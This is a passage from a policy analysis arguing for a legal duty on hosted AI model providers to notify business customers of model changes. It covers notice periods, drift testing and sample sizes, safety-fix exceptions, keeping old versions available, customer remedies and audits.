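Models also change too often for the longest of these notice periods. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use eight weeks before redirecting its name. Under the phone rules' six-month notice period, it would have had to announce the redirect about four months before releasing the model. DeepSeek changed the model behind "deepseek-chat" about every two months, so under the chip makers' 90-day period its customers would usually have been preparing for one or two changes at once. But both cases involve replacing a model under an existing name. A provider that gives each new model its own name can release one every week without shortening anyone's notice.

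These procedures cover only changes that the supplier knows about. Neither a 90-day notice nor an FDA plan would have warned customers of Anthropic's server faults in 2025, because Anthropic hadn't planned them. Chip makers publish lists of the faults they discover later, and Altera updates its lists through its advisories. Anthropic's faults came and went, unlike a chip's design fault, which stays the same while engineers look for it.

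## A notice duty for model providers, part by part

Phone companies must warn their competitors before changing their networks, and chip makers usually warn their customers, but most businesses that build on hosted AI models have no right to a warning. The argument for giving them one has four premises:

1. Downstream developers depend on the model provider.
2. They cannot reliably see the provider's changes for themselves.
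3. They need time to adapt.
4. Notice costs the provider less than silence costs its customers.

The argument works only if every premise holds. A business that could move to another provider in an afternoon, for example, would need little protection.

### Rival providers and the cost of switching

Opponents of a duty can reply that providers already compete, so a provider that promised more notice would win customers if they valued it. Providers' promises differ, from Anthropic's 60 days to OpenAI's six months, and DeepSeek dropped its plan to redirect V4 Pro after users objected.

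But customers can rarely get a binding promise of notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined the public terms of five model providers and the hosting company Together AI, and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Providers put notice periods in their documentation, which they can edit. Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4.1 and Mistral's retirement of Mistral Large 2411. In both, customers got half the promised notice, which for Mistral meant three months instead of six. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private.

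A duty to disclose changes would also make competition between providers work better, because customers can respond only to changes they know about. DeepSeek's users could object to its plan because the company had announced it, but customers who never hear about a filter edit won't switch providers over it.

The reply that switching takes little work is stronger. In Kim's study, the simplest products needed only a few new lines of code to move off a retired model. Products in which the model uses tools needed 63, and those that search a collection of documents needed 155. These figures leave out the work of checking that the new model is good enough.

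*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes that work at Verint, whose question-answering system handles about 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call-centre staff. When Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, Verint tested 11 possible replacements. It rejected two that could not keep to the required output format, three that were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic scoring was. The old instructions worked surprisingly well on the new models, and Verint ended up with a cheaper and faster system that was at least as accurate. The switch went well, but only after a careful comparison with the old model while it was still running. Verint has more than a dozen products that use such models, and each has to be moved to a new one about once a year.

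### Pinning a version and testing it

Customers can also pin a snapshot and test any successor before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues propose that developers first write down what the product requires, for example that at least 95% of the database code the model writes must pass its tests and that every answer in a structured format must be valid. Developers then group test prompts by the kind of damage a mistake would do, run each prompt several times, and adopt the new version only if every group passes. Checking each group separately keeps a gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

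This is the right way to choose a successor, and no law could replace it, since the provider doesn't know which mistakes matter to each customer. But the procedure can block an update only if the update waits for the developer's decision. When a provider points a model name to a different model or edits its hidden instructions, the product's behaviour changes at once. Chishti and colleagues concede that they set their pass marks by intuition and that developers can't tell why a test failed without disclosure from the provider.

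Pinning a snapshot also doesn't stop the software around it from changing. According to Facchini, OpenAI warns in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year.

Two experiments suggest that pinned models change in practice. Facchini asked the dated GPT-4.1 snapshot how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 the snapshot favoured founders from elite universities. A year later it still did, but by about four fifths as much. The experiment did not measure how much results vary between runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behaviour. Between June and August, one part of the bias measured in a pinned model halved, another stayed exactly the same, and the model's tendency to reason before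 answering shifted.

### How long customers take to adapt

Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown date. The median move came 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. Reviewers of a sample classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, so some of the late moves did little harm.

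Late moves were less common when providers gave longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of moves came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13% came late. The comparison covers 13 retirements and is not conclusive. Replacing the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning, and 97% of moves from one OpenAI preview model came late despite six months' notice.

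Kim found several developers who learned of a retirement from an error message, and points out that an emailed notice does not reach the right person if a contractor opened the account. In about 8% of the genuine moves, the product had been hiding the failure. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Time to adapt therefore helps only if the warning reaches someone who maintains the software.

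### What notice and silence cost

Suppose a provider wants to switch an alias that 20,000 businesses use to a model that is €10,000 a day cheaper to run. Giving 30 days' notice delays the saving, which costs the provider up to €300,000. Without notice, each business whose product gets worse spends 20 hours finding out why, which costs €1,200 at €60 an hour. Switching without notice therefore costs more overall than giving notice if it harms more than 250 businesses, or 1.25% of them.

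The figures above are invented, but updates do seem to harm some uses even when they improve the model overall. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer had fallen by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics questions rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the questions got reliably worse. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. These percentages don't measure how many businesses an update harms, but a firm whose product depends on one narrow task could find that the model gets worse at that task while its average score rises.

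Thirty days' notice of an edit that affects ten customers would cost more than it saved, so a notice duty needs a threshold. Even when notice would save more than it costs, a provider has little reason to give it voluntarily, because the provider pays for the delay and the savings go to its customers. Few of the developers in Kim's data moved to another provider, so the provider bears little of the loss that an unannounced change causes its customers.

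### Which providers should give notice

A notice duty could cover every company that sells access to a hosted model or only the largest. Large providers have the most customers who depend on them and can spread the cost. But nearly all the suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring were to open-weight models, which many smaller companies host, so a rule for a few famous developers would miss most of them. The computing power used in training, which is the test in California's law, is also a poor guide to which providers to cover, because a business can depend as heavily on a small model as on a large one.

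The duty could have two levels. Every company that sells access to a model would keep a public, dated log of changes, which costs little. Companies with more than, say, 1,000 business customers would also have to give advance notice and keep old versions running for a time. Any threshold would be arbitrary, but a provider can check this one by counting its accounts. Cloud hosts and resellers would have to pass notices on within a day or two so that their customers have time to prepare. A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs no notice, since it decides when to change versions.

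### What should trigger the duty

Laws often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining those terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing them with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
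| Drift | A shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts, beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, computing limits or the software that splits text into tokens | Record the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the easiest to enforce because it depends on what the provider does rather than on test results. It would also cover the edits that fall outside most existing laws. For routing, it should apply only to changes in the routing rules, since sending one request to a less busy server is not worth recording.

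As a basis for a notice duty, the proposal has three gaps. It does not require advance warning. It does not cover retiring a model, because retirement is not a modification. And its list of components leaves out numerical precision, which Abraham and Bucknall class with changes to the model itself. Tests would therefore have to detect a drop in precision, and they may not. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its general-knowledge score by only a third of a percentage point. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, a tester would need about 250,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It is much simpler to add new weights and new precision to the list, so that the provider's own action triggers the duty.

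### Measuring drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging AI systems in use, define drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g gives the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. A tester runs a fixed set of requests through both versions and counts the differences. If 50 of 1,000 outcomes change, D is 5%. Drift shows which requests to inspect, but it is not itself a failure, because some of the changes may be improvements. It also misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well, and the outcomes can then be "right" and "wrong".

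An unchanged model also produces some drift, up to 7.0% in Chen and colleagues' opinion survey, so a fixed threshold of 5% could raise an alarm when nothing had changed. The provider should first run the old version twice to measure this noise, and the threshold should be a set margin above it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states the smallest change it could detect. A notice duty should require providers to publish that figure, because without it businesses can't tell how large a change a "no drift found" result might have missed.

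### How many test requests a provider needs

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for the number of requests needed to detect such a fall when both versions of the model receive the same requests.

Score each request +1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is the fall in accuracy, d, which here is 0.03. The average of the squared scores is D, because every changed request contributes 1. The variance is therefore D − d². With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall, the number of requests is

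N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d² ≈ 7.85 × (D − 0.0009) / 0.0009

The same fall of three points can come from few changed answers or many, and N depends on which.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drift (D) | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 254 |
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 429 |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 603 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 12.2% | 1,057 |

The last row assumes that the two versions' mistakes are unrelated. Since nobody knows D beforehand, a provider should plan for about 1,057 requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a different method and similarly recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas and calculators give about half the right number if the user applies a popular shortcut, so a duty should specify the formula.

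Chishti and colleagues explain why a single average is not enough. A provider that reports separately on five kinds of task needs about 5,300 requests, which is manageable for a company that handles 160,000 calls a day from one email-handling shop. The shop could detect the fall in one of its four model calls with the 1,140 checked emails it already keeps.

Providers may tune their models to whatever test set a regulator chooses, so that the test answers stay the same while other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, and acknowledge that this would reduce the problem but not end it. Rotation is compatible with using fixed requests if both versions are still running, because the tester can write new questions for each update and ask the old and new versions the same questions on the same day.

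### What a notice should contain and how it should arrive

A useful notice gives the date, the old and new version names, the component that changed, the reason, and any settings that the new version will reject. It also reports test results by type of task, including those where the new version does worse. It does not need to include the text of a hidden instruction or the rules of a filter.

The notice also has to state how the provider scored the answers. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on following instructions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under scoring that allowed small formatting errors. A person reading the answers would barely notice the difference, but software that needs an exact format would fail more often. A notice that gave only the lenient score would mislead the businesses that rely on such software.

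Kim recommends putting retirement warnings in the API's responses and in the logs of the provider's software tools, where they reach the running product. Facchini proposes that every response record the model name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system. A business could then use its own logs to date a change.

Customers might ignore notices if there were too many. A provider that edits its system prompt every week would make 52 log entries a year, and few businesses would read them all. The log should be a file that software can search. Direct warnings should go only to customers who use the affected model, and only when a change exceeds the capability or drift threshold. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce two or three unnecessary warnings from those 52 edits, which seems tolerable.

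### Urgent fixes and attackers

The most serious objection is that notice delays safety fixes and shows attackers how long they have to exploit a flaw. Notice of ranking changes raises a similar worry about spammers, and in both cases the danger depends on the notice's timing and detail. A provider should be free to make an urgent fix immediately and disclose it afterwards within a fixed time, such as the 48 hours in Australia's news bargaining code.

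Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows what such a disclosure can include. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored the model on 1 July with a new filter. The day before, it announced that the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but would also stop more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic would tell users about each blocked request and send it to an older Claude model instead. Software firms learned what might break, while attackers learned little more than that a known technique no longer worked.

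If the exception is loose, a provider could avoid the duty by describing almost any restriction as a safety fix. The provider should have to show that someone could have exploited the warning to cause harm. In June 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited the new model's usefulness for AI research, and that it withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The model was only a day old, so a duty that covered only changes after launch would probably have missed those limits. Providers should therefore also disclose restrictions at launch, as the starting point for the log.

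### Keeping the old version available

Notice is worth much more if the old and new versions run side by side, because customers can then compare them on their own requests. Keeping the old version running takes computing power. If a provider has to reserve 64 chips for it at €3 an hour each, the cost is €4,608 a day, or about €840,000 over six months. That is about €420 each for 2,000 remaining customers, but about €42,000 each if only 20 remain. The duty could require a provider to keep an old version available at its normal price for a set period, then let it charge the full cost to customers who want it for longer.

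Old versions may also have known flaws. The provider can fix many of these without withdrawing the model by adding a filter around the old weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and recording the change. If a dangerous flaw is in the weights, the safety exception should let the provider end the overlap early and explain why.

No overlap rule can protect customers from a government order. Businesses that used Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days without warning, and only those with a second model ready could continue as before.

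### Five changes under the duty

The table applies these rules to five kinds of change. The periods are proposals, since no study has tested them for hosted models.

| Change | What triggers the duty | When customers hear | What happens to the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot behind an alias | New weights | 30 days before | Customers can pin it until its retirement |
| Urgent safety fix | Component | Within 48 hours after | The provider may withdraw it at once |
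| Lower numerical precision | Precision, added to the component list | 30 days before, with a new snapshot name | Customers can pin it until its retirement |
| Retirement | A separate trigger | At least 6 months before | It runs until the retirement date |
| Accidental fault | The provider's confirmation of the fault | Within 48 hours of confirmation | The provider restores normal service |

Thirty days' notice is enough when a provider moves an alias, because a customer who isn't ready can pin the old snapshot in a few minutes. This works only if the old snapshot has its own name and stays available long enough. If a provider redirects a stable name and shuts down the old model at the same time, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the change is in effect a retirement and the customer should get the longer notice period.

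Six months' notice before a model is retired is a compromise. In Kim's data, most moves were still late with about that much notice, so warnings in the API's responses may matter as much as the extra months. Models that customers have fine-tuned should get a year's notice, because moving off them takes the most work. A provider that wants to replace models every few weeks could state each one's end date at launch, so that businesses know the limit before they build on it.

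A model served at lower precision should have its own snapshot name, because lower precision changes the answers even though the training is the same. If the change makes no difference to customers, a new name is little burden for the provider.

For accidental faults, the duty can only shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, and the provider has to look for them. A daily test would find some faults quickly and miss others. Suppose a routing fault affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did at its peak in August 2025, and half of those answers go wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to 87%, and a test needs about 200 requests to detect the drop. When the same fault affected only 0.8% of requests, accuracy would have fallen by 0.4 points, and detecting that could have taken about 48,000 requests. Customers' complaints will therefore remain an important way to find faults, and providers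 should have to investigate them and publish the dates.

### What customers could claim

For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent to the P2B Regulation's rule on void changes is a right to have the old version back until the notice period ends. This right also gives the provider a reason not to delete the old version too soon. If a provider retires a model without enough notice, the same right would postpone the shutdown.

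Some customers will already have lost money by then. Say the email-handling shop pays €0.002 for each of its 160,000 daily calls, or €320 a day. An unannounced fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% gives its staff 243 hours of extra work a day, which costs €6,075 at €25 an hour. A refund of fees would cover about 5% of the loss. Full compensation would make the provider pay about 19 times what it earned from the shop, and it might respond by raising prices or refusing small customers. Instead, customers could claim proven losses up to a cap, such as three months of fees. For the shop that is €28,800, or just under five days of losses. This is modest, but it would let most firms recover if the provider also brought back the old version.

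Contract rights alone would leave many breaches unpunished. If a hidden change costs each of 10,000 customers €50, the total loss is €500,000, but customers are unlikely to sue over so little. A regulator can fine the provider for the whole breach, although the customers usually receive none of the money. The duty therefore needs both fines for failing to keep an honest log and contract rights for businesses with losses large enough to pursue.

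### Who would check

Outside testers can find undisclosed changes only if the provider's contract allows them to test. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set time. But a ban on commercial aims would exclude most professional auditors, as well as a shop that tests the service it buys, so the rule should instead exclude tests meant to help build a competing model. Testers should also notify the provider only after testing, because a provider that knows who is testing could treat their requests differently.

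Testers see only answers, so they can't tell whether a provider has recorded every edit to a filter. An auditor with access to the provider's internal records can compare them with the public log. If the provider has left 5% of its changes out of the log, a random sample of 100 internal entries has a 99.4% chance of including at least one missing change. The audit depends on complete internal records, so cryptographic or hardware proofs of the served model would be a useful addition once they are cheap enough.

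Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist such rules, which would raise their costs and expose them to more scrutiny. But notices could also make other checks cheaper. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and they can rely on that audit for up to a year even if the model behind the tool changes. Facchini argues that audits should be repeated when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Employers can do this only if providers announce their changes.
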